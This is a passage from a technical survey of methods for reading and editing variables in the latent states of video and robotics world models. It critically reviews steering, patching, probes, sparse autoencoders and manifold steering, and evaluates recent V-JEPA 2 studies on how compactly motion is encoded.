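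Patching needs no training, but it transfers everything at the site that differs between the two inputs. If the clean frame has both a different ball position and a different score, the patch may copy both. In an autonomous rollout of DreamerV3 with the same actions and noise, only the latent state carries information forward. Patching the entire state therefore always gives a recovery rate of 1, so only a partial patch can help locate a variable.

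Causal tracing is a variant that adds random noise to all components of the model and then restores them one at a time. A high recovery rate shows that restoring one component is enough to bring back the output, but not that the component is necessary, since another may contain a copy.

### Steering vectors and inverted probes

Steering adds a direction to the activation, scaled by a strength $\alpha$. The simplest direction is a difference of means:

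$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}})$$

The two averages are taken over activations where the variable is high and activations where it is low. Yao and colleagues split their training examples at the median. It is also common to use the weights $w$ of a linear regression as the direction, as Zhang did with IRIS.

The best direction for reading a variable can differ considerably from the best direction for writing it. For example, a state might consist of two numbers, $h = (p + l,\ l)$, where $p$ is the position of a block and $l$ is the brightness of the lighting. A perfect probe for $p$ subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). To increase $p$ by 1 without changing $l$, an edit should add (1, 0). Moving along the probe's weights until the readout rises by 1 adds (0.5, −0.5) instead, which also lowers the brightness by 0.5.

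If position and brightness vary independently in the data, the difference of means points along (1, 0) and gives the correct edit. But if brighter frames tend to have blocks further to the right, the difference of means also has a component along (1, 1), so the edit brightens the scene as well. Correlated variables can therefore make a difference of means go wrong, just as noise shared by two activations can make regression weights go wrong.

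Neither method determines how far to move. Inverting a probe does. If the probe computes $g(h) = Ph + b$ and the requested value is $y^*$, the edit is:

$$h' = h + P^{+}\big(y^* - g(h)\big)$$

$P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which gives the shortest change that produces the requested readout, or the closest possible readout if that one can't be reached. With one variable, this change is $w\,(y^* - g(h)) / \lVert w \rVert^2$, so in the example it again adds (0.5, −0.5). But if the probe covers both $p$ and $l$, and the edit should raise $p$ by 1 and leave $l$ unchanged, the same formula gives (1, 0). Including the variables that should stay fixed can correct the edit, but only for variables that the engineer has thought of and labelled.

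To test inverted probes and their other editors, Yao and colleagues let each model predict four frames unaided, edited the next one, and scored it against the real frame on a scale from 0 to 100. In Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles, inverting a probe improved STORM's edited frame by 2.17 points, the best result among ten fitted editors. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, it made DreamerV3's edited frame 0.16 points worse. The Cartpole edits had an average length of 1.17, compared with 18.74 for activations patched in from the real frame. Some of that difference comes from the edit strength, which they selected on validation data.

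### Sparse-autoencoder features

The methods so far start with a variable that the investigator has named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and describes each activation as a combination of only a few of them. Challagundla and colleagues give its training loss as:

$$\lVert h - W_d f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad f = \sigma(W_e h + b)$$

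The vector $f$ contains the strengths of the features, $W_e$ and $W_d$ encode and decode them, and $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation and the second penalises the use of many features. To write, the investigator clamps one feature $f_j$ to a chosen strength $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - f_j)\,d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction, a column of $W_d$. If the feature has strength 2 and the investigator wants it to be 5, the edit adds three times that direction. Because the edit adds this difference to the original activation instead of substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction, it keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

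Training the autoencoder requires many activations, and someone must work out what each feature stands for. A single variable may be split among several features. If one feature is active for blocks on the left and another for blocks on the right, raising the second without lowering the first gives a state with both active. The usual quality scores, such as reconstruction error and the share of features that are never active, do not measure whether clamping a feature changes the model's predictions as intended.

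### Learned subspaces

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns where to make an interchange intervention. It looks for a matrix $R$ whose $k$ rows are perpendicular directions of length one, and swaps only the components along those directions:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}\big(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Training $R$ requires pairs of inputs and, for each pair, the output that the simple causal model predicts after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs match these predictions, while the network itself stays frozen. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to compare pairs of shapes. Inspecting its weights did not reveal whether it had learned the simple algorithm, but DAS found a rotation of its activations under which the algorithm matched the network.

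Because DAS searches for directions that give the right answer, success on its training pairs is weak evidence. The subspace should also work on new pairs, including new combinations of the other variables. The more flexible the search, the weaker the evidence from the training pairs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a method allowed to use arbitrarily complex mappings can find meaningless alignments. DAS limits this freedom by allowing only a rotation.

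LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace representation finetuning, also edits a small subspace but calculates the new values instead of copying them:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}\big(Wh + b - Rh\big)$$

$Rh$ is the current content of the subspace, $Wh + b$ is its target content, and $R^{\top}$ writes the difference back into the full activation. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ so that the frozen model gives the desired output. In their version for world models, Yao and colleagues added a term for the requested change and trained the editor to make the edited frame match the real one. Since LoReFT learns whatever reduces the difference between these frames, it may learn a general correction to the model's predictions instead of a way to set the requested variable.

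### Manifold steering

Straight-line edits can fail even between two natural activations. Suppose the activations that represent a block's angle lie on a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from 0 to 180 degrees is the centre of the circle, which does not correspond to any angle. Manifold steering instead follows the manifold, the curve or surface on which the natural activations lie, which in this example is the circle.

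Wurgaft and colleagues average the activations for each value of a variable and fit a smooth curve $s$ through the averages. The curve assigns an activation to each position $u$ along it. Linear steering between the activations $h_0$ and $h_1$ passes through

$$(1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, while manifold steering passes through

$$s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big), \qquad u_i = s^{-1}(h_i).$$

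Wurgaft and colleagues first tested manifold steering on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations along the fitted curve shifted the model's answer through the days in order. Linear steering, which moves them in a straight line, often made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also measured how far the model's output distributions strayed from those it produces without intervention. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 with manifold steering and 0.93 with linear steering, and across four tasks manifold steering was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. They then worked backwards from the outputs, searching for activations that would make them change naturally. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

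Wurgaft and colleagues' world-model experiment used Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth to escape from a valley. The model encodes each frame as 64 numbers, combines them with the action in a recurrent memory, and decodes the next frame. The researchers collected activations from 100 runs and fitted a curve for the car's position. They then moved the encoder's output from position −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps, either along this curve or along a straight line. The decoded frames showed the car climbing smoothly when the output followed the curve, but blurring and then jumping to its destination when the output followed the straight line.

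The decoded frames are good evidence that the shape of the path affects the next prediction. The numerical result for Mountain Car is weaker evidence. Distances along the fitted activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the "behaviour" curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the behaviour curve came from a position readout that compares the encoder's output with the same averages used to fit the activation curve. This readout measures the edited activation, not the model's subsequent prediction.

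Both paths end at the same activation, so an engineer who wants position 0.4 and already has the average activation for it could substitute that average directly. The curve is useful for values between the averages, or for edits that cover only part of the distance. Replacing the whole activation with an average would also erase other variables. This hardly matters in Mountain Car, where little besides the car's position changes from frame to frame, but it would matter in a scene with several objects. In a language-model task on a 5 by 5 grid, Wurgaft and colleagues steered horizontal and vertical position separately, using a fitted surface instead of a curve.

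They also had to know the order of each variable's values and have examples across the whole range. With few examples, the method can make results worse. Yao and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with shortest paths through a network of training activations. In Cartpole, with 36 training events, this version made STORM's edited frame 2.78 points worse, while random edits of the same length barely changed it (+0.02).

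### Activations from the desired situation

An engineer can use an activation from the desired situation only if the model can observe that situation, or one like it. Otherwise, an editor has to infer the edit from the current state and the request.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Needed at the moment of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | nothing | activation from the desired situation |
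| DAS | pairs of inputs with expected outputs | activation from the desired situation |
| Ablation, projection | averages or a direction | current activation |
| Difference of means | examples with high and low values | chosen strength |
| Inverted probe | labelled activations | requested value |
| Sparse autoencoder | many activations and an interpretation of the features | requested feature strength |
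| LoReFT | examples with the desired output | current activation and, in some versions, a request |
| Manifold steering | labelled activations across the range | requested value |

To measure what a perfect reference can achieve, Yao and colleagues patched in activations computed from the real observations. For DreamerV3, these were the logits that the encoder produces from the real frame, so the patch is close to giving the model one real frame. It serves as an upper reference point, but a planner could not use it to correct a frame it has not yet observed.

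The patch improved the edited frame in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, and beat the best of the ten fitted editors in eight. In Crafter it improved DIAMOND's frame by 15.23 points, compared with 0.89 for the best editor. The exception was DreamerV3 in Cartpole, where LoReFT gained 2.57 points and the patch 0.52. The fitted editors had 15 to 36 training events per task, so the gap does not show how well they would do with more data.

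These experiments repair wrong predictions. A counterfactual edit, such as moving a block that is actually on the left, has no real frame to serve as a reference. In simulation, the investigator can render the changed scene and encode it. With a real robot, the investigator would have to move the block and take another picture, or rely on a fitted editor.

### Off-distribution edits and controls

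An edit is off-distribution if it creates an activation that the model would not produce on any normal input, as a large steering step can. Limiting the length of the edit helps, and Yao and colleagues capped most of their fitted edits at the 90th percentile of correction lengths in the training data. But a short edit can still be off-distribution if activations normally vary little in its direction. A step of length 1 is ordinary in a direction where they vary by 10 but extreme where they vary by 0.1.

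The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction relative to its normal variation. Challagundla and colleagues include it in their software as a test for unusual states. The distance assumes that the activations form a single cloud around their average, so it fails for curved sets. For angles spread evenly around a circle, the average is the empty centre, where the Mahalanobis distance is zero. A low distance therefore does not prove that an edited state is natural.

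Controls help rule out effects that the intended edit did not cause. The most basic control runs the same rollout without an edit to show what would have happened anyway. Another uses a random direction of the same length to test whether the size of the disturbance alone could explain the effect. Zhang's study of IRIS lacks this second control. In Crafter, a low-rank carrier, which predicts a few coefficients of a correction, improved DreamerV3's edited frame by 0.12 points. Random edits of the same length improved it by 0.46, so the carrier's gain is no evidence that it had found a useful direction.

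Random directions are still an easy baseline to beat because, in a space of $n$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ along any given direction, or 4% for DreamerV3's 512 logits. Almost any direction along which activations naturally vary might do better. A wrong target is a harder test because the edit is just as large and comes from real activations, but has the wrong content. Yao and colleagues patched DreamerV3 in Crafter with activations from images eight steps too old. The average edit had nearly the same length (73.47 instead of 73.64), but its effect on the edited frame changed from a gain of 2.71 points to a loss of 0.48. The benefit therefore depended on the content of the reference and not just on using natural activations.

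Requesting no change tests whether an editing method's effect depends on the requested target. When Yao and colleagues gave LoReFT the real target in Cartpole, it improved DreamerV3's next eight frames by 3.22 points on average. The improvement was also 3.22 points when they requested that the predicted scene stay the same. LoReFT had apparently learned much the same correction for every request, which may be useful for repairing predictions but doesn't give control over a chosen variable. The inverted probe on STORM in Crafter did better on this test, as its gain fell from 2.06 points with the real target to 0.31 when no change was requested.

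When an editor does badly, rescaling the reference edit to the same length helps show whether the editor's changes were too small or in the wrong direction. In Crafter, LoReFT's edits had little effect on DIAMOND. The reference edit also had little effect when Yao and colleagues shrank it to the same length, so LoReFT's edits were mainly too small. On DreamerV3, an editor based on principal components and ridge regression made later frames worse, but the reference edit at the same length improved them, so that editor's direction was wrong.

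### WorldModelLens

These tests usually need new code for each world model. Challagundla and colleagues built open-source software, WorldModelLens, around their common description of world models. It provides one interface for probing, patching and sparse autoencoders. An adapter translates each model's encoder, transition and optional heads into that interface. The analyses check which heads a model has and skip those it lacks.

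The software accesses activations through hooks, small functions that run just before or after a chosen component. A hook receives the activation, the time step and the trajectory so far, and it can record or replace the activation. The user can restrict a hook to one time step or a range of steps. Caching records activations for later analysis and, for long rollouts, can move them from the graphics processor to ordinary memory or disk.

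Two functions are specific to world models. Imagination lets the user start a rollout from any state. Intervention replay reruns a recorded trajectory with an edit applied, so the user can compare the model's predicted futures with and without the edit.

Challagundla and colleagues measured how much the software slows I-JEPA, a joint-embedding model that predicts hidden parts of an image. One step took 202.5 milliseconds without the software and 227.4 milliseconds with inactive hooks, about 12% longer. Recording every activation took 1,360.4 milliseconds, nearly seven times as long as the bare model. They describe these timings as provisional and have not yet reported the hardware or the variation between runs. The percentage slowdown may also differ for a smaller, faster model.

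The only full demonstration by Challagundla and colleagues is also on I-JEPA. For each of four layers in its predictor, they compared the image patches that received the most attention with those that integrated gradients, an attribution method, ranked as most important for the prediction. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. This is a reason not to treat attention as an explanation, but the experiment does not test a write. I-JEPA has no actions and no sequence of time steps, so the demonstration can't show whether imagination and intervention replay work as intended. Challagundla and colleagues also provide adapters for Dreamer, PlaNet, IRIS and TD-MPC2, some of which reimplement the architecture instead of loading the published weights, and list a full-scale study of Dreamer as work in progress.

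## Whether a variable has a compact place in the latent state

Most of the editing methods above act on a direction or a subspace, so the number of examples they need and their effect on other variables depend on how many directions encode the variable. If one or two linear directions encode a rolling ball's heading (the direction in which it moves), an engineer can find them with few labelled clips and edit them with little effect on other variables. If hundreds of directions encode it, the fit needs more examples and the edit is more likely to disturb other variables. On average, a random subspace with $k$ of a state's $d$ dimensions contains a share $k/d$ of the squared length of an unrelated direction. In a state of 1,024 numbers, that is 0.1% for one dimension, 5% for 50 and 57% for 584.

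A variable stored in several places is harder to edit than to read. If ten parts of a state each hold a copy of the heading, a probe can read any one of them, but editing one copy leaves nine that contradict it. A variable can be compact without being confined to a few neurons, because a single direction can give weight to every number in the state.

### Motion in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, a video encoder that learns by filling in missing pixels. The probes had to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones in IntPhys, a benchmark of matched pairs where, for example, an object vanishes in one version. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the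 way through the encoder, and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably. Joseph and colleagues call the region where the jump occurs the Physics Emergence Zone.

To test variables with exact values, the study used 392 short simulated clips of a single ball, combining eight headings, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but they could read the heading reliably only at the zone. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, the heading suddenly became readable from individual video patches between layers 7 and 8.

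Joseph and colleagues then interfered with the attention in the zone, through which each patch draws on the others. They blocked attention to patches that were close in space, in time or both, and measured three scores:

| Blocked attention | Heading, R² | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
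| up to 3 patches and 1 time step away | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last row is good evidence that V-JEPA 2 needs local comparisons across space and time to work out a heading. The result on ImageNet, a test of recognising still images, rules out general damage at that setting, although at the widest setting ImageNet accuracy also collapsed, to 11.2%. Blocking attention tests how the encoder computes the heading, so it doesn't show how many directions hold the result.

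### Counting directions with repeated probes

Joseph and colleagues counted the directions with essentially the INLP procedure from amnesic probing, recording how many successive probes they could train before performance fell close to chance. Each heading probe predicts a sine and a cosine, so each round removes two directions. At the zone, they could train about 40 to 50 probes for heading and about 20 for the possible-or-impossible distinction.

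The count depends heavily on when the procedure stops. The figure of 40 to 50 comes from stopping once R² falls below 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, Joseph and colleagues list a 136-dimensional heading subspace at layer 8, which corresponds to 68 probes. In their steering experiment, which used fewer clips, 25 probes were enough to reach the 0.1 threshold at that layer.

The count can also exceed the number of directions that an edit needs. In the earlier example, the state $h = (p + l,\ l)$ encoded a block's position $p$ and the brightness $l$, and the best probe for $p$ had the weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves $p/2 + l$ in both coordinates. If position and brightness are independent and have equal variance, a second probe still recovers the position with an R² of 0.2, so the procedure counts two directions. But adding (1, 0) to the state changes only the position, so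 an edit needs just one.

In real networks, INLP can remove many more directions than LEACE. For BERT's dependency labels, INLP removed 738 and LEACE removed 41. For a heading expressed as a sine and a cosine, LEACE would need to remove at most two. A long series of successful probes therefore shows that many directions carry traces of the heading, but not that the heading needs many directions.

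Joseph and colleagues also compared the heading subspace with the subspace that distinguishes possible from impossible videos. From the zone up to layer 19, between 7% and 13% of the possibility subspace lay within the heading subspace, about what they expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. They take this as evidence against a physics engine inside the model, since an engine would reuse its motion variables to judge whether a video is possible. The low overlap is evidence against a shared linear subspace, but the judgment could still depend on the heading through a nonlinear computation.

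### Steering one probe or all of them

If the heading has a compact place, changing a few directions should be enough to change it. Joseph and colleagues tested this at layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large. They collected the weights of their successive probes into a subspace with basis $V$ and replaced only the part of the activation inside it:

$$x^* = V c^* + (x - V V^{\top} x)$$

The coordinates $c^*$ were chosen so that all the probes would output the target heading. With a single probe, the decoded heading was still more than 80 degrees off target, but with all of them the reported error was below 0.5 degrees.

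The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the edit solves for an activation on which the steering probes give the right answer. If the same probes also measured the error, it was almost certain to be tiny. A stricter test in the appendix trained the steering probes on 240 clips and a separate probe on the other 103. Before the edit, the separate probe's reading was on average 82.9 degrees from the target. After the edit, the error was still above 50 degrees with one to five steering probes, but fell to 11.9 degrees with 20.

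Joseph and colleagues also report that the probe's reading moved away from the true heading as it approached the target. They take this as confirmation that they shifted the representation itself, but a probe that outputs only one angle can hardly approach the target without moving away from the true heading.

Their results show that edits along the weights of a few probes barely affect a different probe. They do not show that every edit needs dozens of directions. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations for clips with headings $A$ and $B$, and let $g$ be any linear probe that reads both averages correctly as $y_A$ and $y_B$. Adding the difference of means to a clip with heading $A$ then gives:

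$$g(h + \mu_B - \mu_A) = g(h) + y_B - y_A \approx y_B$$

A single added vector is therefore enough for every such probe. With eight headings, these vectors all fit in seven dimensions. The separate probe had an average error of only 4.9 degrees on unedited clips, so it should come close to meeting the condition. If Joseph and colleagues had steered with differences of means, the same readout could have made the heading look compact.

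A probe's readout also can't settle the question either way. As Joseph and colleagues describe the experiment, they applied the probe to the edited activations at layer 8 without running the 15 later layers or V-JEPA 2's predictor. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that JEPA models have no image decoder for viewing the result. An investigator could use the predictor as another test by editing the activations for a clip of a ball rolling right so that they represent it rolling up, letting the predictor forecast the hidden part of the video, and comparing the forecast with the encoder's activations for a real clip of a ball rolling up.

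How many dimensions encode the heading also depends on the layer, and the predictor receives the encoder's final output, not layer 8. Near the output, Joseph and colleagues needed up to 80 probes with the looser threshold. With the stricter one, their table lists 400 dimensions for each of the last four layers. That round number looks like a limit on the number of probes, so the procedure may have stopped before finding every dimension that encodes the heading there.

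### A subspace with 57% of the dimensions

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also studies headings in V-JEPA 2 Large, using 400 synthetic clips with eight headings. It combines sparse probes, principal components and differences of means to find a "distributed subspace" that takes up 57% of the latent dimensions. Ablating this subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions.

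The 57% may not be comparable with the counts of Joseph and colleagues. If it were a share of directions, a state of 1,024 numbers would have about 584 independent ones. But if each clip contributes one averaged activation, 400 clips can span at most 400 directions. More plausibly, 57% of the individual numbers receive some weight from the sparse probe, which sets the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero. A single direction can involve that many numbers, so the figure would then describe how many neurons the probe uses, not how many directions an edit needs.

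The factor of 43 is strong evidence that the chosen subspace is special if each control removes a random subspace of the same size. If the chosen subspace really has 584 dimensions and each control removes only one random direction, a factor of 43 would be unremarkable, because the ablation would remove several hundred times as much of a typical activation as each control. The abstract mentions "four matched controls" but does not specify what they match.

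*AVL-JEPA* (2026) removes between 1 and 40 dimensions from a latent world model and compares each removal with that of a random subspace of the same dimension. This comparison can still be unfair, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In its test on V-JEPA features, *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) therefore compares removing a 24-dimensional speed subspace with removing a random 24-dimensional subspace that accounts for the same energy (squared length).

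*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* introduces two measures of portability, SAS for subspace alignment and RCE for retained causal effect. It reports values of 0.35 and 0.99 and concludes that causal structure is more stable than its geometry. The abstract gives no formula for either measure. Judging by the names, the values show at most that subspaces found in different settings point in rather different directions but have almost the same effect. Large subspaces make such a result easier to get. If two random subspaces each cover 57% of the dimensions, a vector in one already has, on average, 57% of its squared length in the other.

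The abstract also does not specify which output the ablation affected. It was most likely the output of a heading classifier, because the interventions act on the frozen encoder. The evidence would then come from a classifier's output, like that of Joseph and colleagues. The factor fell from 43 to 5.3 on real videos, and it was 54 in the larger V-JEPA 2 Huge.

The two studies seem to disagree about when the heading appears. In the workshop study, a probe identified which of eight headings was present with 96% accuracy at layer 4, well before the zone, but this is an easier task than predicting an angle. Joseph and colleagues also found that probes on averaged patches improve more gradually than probes on single patches, and at layer 3 their procedure took 57 probes to exhaust the heading. Much of the information is present before the zone, so the abrupt change there is probably in how accessible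 it is from a single patch.

### One vector for physical plausibility

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) steered an encoder with a single vector, in apparent contrast with the dozens of probes for V-JEPA 2. The encoder was VideoMAE-base, an older and smaller relative of VideoMAE-v2 with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Alam trained a linear probe on IntPhys to separate possible from impossible videos, scaled its weight vector to length one, multiplied it by a steering strength, and added the result to every patch at layer 5. The probe's average probability that a video was impossible rose from 0.595 without steering to 1 at a strength of 5, and fell to 0 at a strength of −5.

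Alam took these readings from the same layer-5 probe that supplied the vector, so using the vector was bound to change them. Joseph and colleagues used a separate probe in their stricter test and found that a few probe directions were not enough. This difference in scoring alone could explain why one vector worked for Alam.

Alam also injected the vector at each layer in turn. Injections at layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's verdicts, but injections at layers 6 to 11 never did. This difference does not locate the effect, because the probe reads layer 5, which the model computes before the later layers. Injecting the vector at a later layer could not have changed the reading, whatever that layer contains.

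The injections at earlier layers are a little more informative. Even at layer 0, the vector flipped the probe's judgment of every video it could flip, which was the quarter that the probe had judged possible. But a transformer layer adds its output to its input, so an injected vector can pass through several layers without much change. Alam does not report how far a random vector of the same length would have moved the probe's output.

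Alam also repeated the probe-and-remove procedure and estimated that physical plausibility occupies two or three directions, compared with about 20 in V-JEPA 2. The lower number probably reflects a weaker signal, since Alam's best probe reached only 70.1% accuracy and fell to chance after a few rounds. Joseph and colleagues similarly counted one dimension in the first five layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, where plausibility was barely decodable. Alam's model also lacks the jump that defines the zone, since the probe at layer 0 already scored 69.8%.

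### Camera motion along a curve

A variable might also follow a short curve that bends through many dimensions. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this for camera motion in V-JEPA 2. Linear probes for 15 types of camera movement ranked a positive example above a negative one more than 90% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In the middle layers, the activations for successive moments of one clip formed a smooth, almost one-dimensional curve.

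Musa and colleagues then moved from the activation at one moment of a clip to the activation at another, along either a straight line or a curve fitted through the activations in between. At each step they retrieved the real frame with the most similar activation. The curve gave a smoother sequence of frames and stayed closer to real activations in nearly all layers. This result was almost guaranteed, because they fitted the curve through the same activations they used to score it. The "steered videos" consist of retrieved frames, so they don't show what V-JEPA 2 would predict from an edited state.

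Each curve also comes from a single clip. As the camera moves steadily upwards, its height, the time and the visible scenery all change together, and any of them could produce a smooth curve. Camera height has a compact place only if the model uses the same few directions, or the same curve, in clips of different scenes. The high probe scores suggest that different clips share some directions for each type of movement, but Musa and colleagues did not steer along those shared directions.

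### Physics simulations and the training objective

Joseph and colleagues contrast their findings with results from Walrus, a transformer that McCabe and colleagues trained on numerical simulations of continuous media such as fluids. They write that low-dimensional edits to Walrus's activations correspond to interpretable physical phenomena, and conclude that compact state variables depend on the training data and the objective. The contrast suggests this but doesn't establish it, because the two cases differ in model, data, variable and editing method at once. Representing an angle also takes at least two directions, while one can be enough for a phenomenon that is either present or absent.

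*PDE-JEPA* (2026) compares objectives more cleanly, using different models on the same fluid simulations. Two principal components accounted for 86% of the variance in a JEPA's averaged states but 45% in VideoMAE's. The objective can therefore affect how widely a state's variance is spread across components. These figures describe the whole state, so a variable that accounts for little of the variance could still be scattered over many components.

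Compactness can also be a goal of training. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) cites a result by Klindt and colleagues that, under a specific Gaussian model of the data, a JEPA recovers the underlying variables up to an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation. Each variable would then have exactly one direction. *I Act Therefore I Am* also proposes an objective that, under certain assumptions, gives each variable its own coordinate, so an engineer could edit one number without first searching for a direction. Nobody has shown that V-JEPA 2's training on internet video meets either set of assumptions.

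### What the counts leave open

The numbers from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE mostly do not conflict, because they measure different things: how many probes it takes to capture all the decodable information about a variable, perhaps how many neurons take part, and whether one vector changes the output of the probe it came from. None measures how many directions the predictor needs to forecast a different motion. The evidence that V-JEPA 2 represents heading in a distributed way is therefore weaker than "dozens of dimensions" suggests, and whether the representation is compact remains untested.

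*CausalAlign* (2026) measures the effect further downstream. It compares linear probes for camera motion in Wan2.2, a video generator, with interventions at the same locations, and scores the interventions by the camera path in the generated video. Probe scores and causal effects both rose at intermediate locations and declined at later ones. This is much better evidence that the generator uses the information, although Wan2.2 is not a latent world-model agent.

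Even if V-JEPA 2's video encoder represents heading compactly, a robot's planner might not have access to it. The encoder in these studies processes a whole clip, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC encodes one frame at a time. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a training target computed from a single frame cannot carry instantaneous velocity, whatever the encoder, because a still image does not show it. In such a model, one would look for heading in the predictor, which combines the states of several frames.

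## Whether one variable can be changed without changing others

A variable encoded in a small part of the latent state can still be hard to edit separately if another variable is encoded in the same part. An edit that moves a block is of little use if it also moves the robot arm beside it. Completeness measures how fully an edit makes the requested change, and selectivity measures how well it leaves everything else unchanged.

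### Completeness and selectivity

Both definitions come from work on language models. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, edit a model's activations and read the result with validation probes, which play no part in making the edit. Each validation probe gives a probability for every possible value of a variable. For an edit that should set a variable to a new value, the scores are:

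$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{goal}}), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(Q_{\text{after}}, Q_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

$P$ is the probe's distribution for the target variable, and $P_{\text{goal}}$ puts all the probability on the requested value. $Q$ is the distribution for a variable that should not change. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and $m$ is the largest distance that $Q$ could have moved.

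Suppose an edit is meant to change the subject of a sentence from singular to plural, and the probe afterwards gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. The edit's completeness is then 0.9. If the probability that another noun is singular drops from 0.8 to 0.6, that noun's distribution has moved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two reliability, which is 0.82 here. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability close to zero.

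They tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between singular and plural verbs. These are the results for four of them in the last layer, each at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (sets a new value, linear) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (sets a new value, nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (removes the variable) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
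| RLACE (removes the variable) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of deleting their directions. It also had the largest effect on BERT's choice of verb. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three scores to a much larger language model, Llama 3 8B.

Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on sentences in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were statistically independent. Otherwise, a probe could rely on the wrong noun and register side effects that never happened.

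In a world model, unrelated variables should be unchanged immediately after an edit, but some of them should change once the transition has run. For example, if an edit places a block in the arm's path, the arm should push it, so a difference from the unedited rollout is not necessarily a side effect.

### One direction for two variables

Correlated training data can leave a model with no direction that moves one variable alone. Let $a$ be the position of a robot arm and $b$ the position of a block, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The arm is usually near the block, so their correlation in the training data is 0.9. If the encoder can keep only one number, the one that loses least (in squared error) is proportional to the average:

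$$h = \frac{a + b}{2}$$

The best linear estimate of both the arm's position and the block's position is $h$. Raising $h$ by 1 therefore raises both estimates by 1, and no edit can change one without changing the other. This is true even though both estimates have an R² of 0.95, which suggests that the model encodes both positions well.

Testing the probes on frames where the arm and block are placed independently would expose the problem. With the arm at 1 and the block at −1, $h$ is 0 and both probes output 0. Across many frames with uncorrelated positions, the R² of the same probes falls to 0.5.

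### Moving the arm and the block in LeWorldModel

Ori Kabeli (2026), in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, tried to edit arm and block positions separately in LeWorldModel. The model had learned Push-T, a task in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. The study was informal, run on a laptop and published as a blog post.

Kabeli edited the encoder's activations in three ways: steering along a direction, patching in tokens from a "donor" frame, and clamping features of a sparse autoencoder. Small neural networks then estimated the arm's position, the block's position and the block's angle from the encoder's output. These readout heads had an R² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. Kabeli tested every method on the same ten frames, all with the arm and block near the centre. The selectivity score is a ratio comparing the change in the target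 with the change in everything else, so an edit that changes everything equally scores about 1.

Steering along ridge-regression weights shifted the arm's position reading by 60 to 340 pixels, with larger steps giving larger shifts. Steering along a difference of means never achieved a ratio much above 2. Patching at first seemed to fail because the donor frames also brought in a different block angle. Moving the arm to the left reached a ratio of 5.49 when the donors had a matching block angle. This result covers only one direction of movement, and ten frames are too few to show how well it would hold elsewhere.

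Kabeli repeated Joseph and colleagues' probe-and-remove procedure and found about 21 directions from which a probe could still read the arm's position. But an edit needed only a single vector to change that position, at least as measured by the readout heads.

No method moved the block alone. Every edit that shifted its horizontal position shifted the arm by nearly as much.

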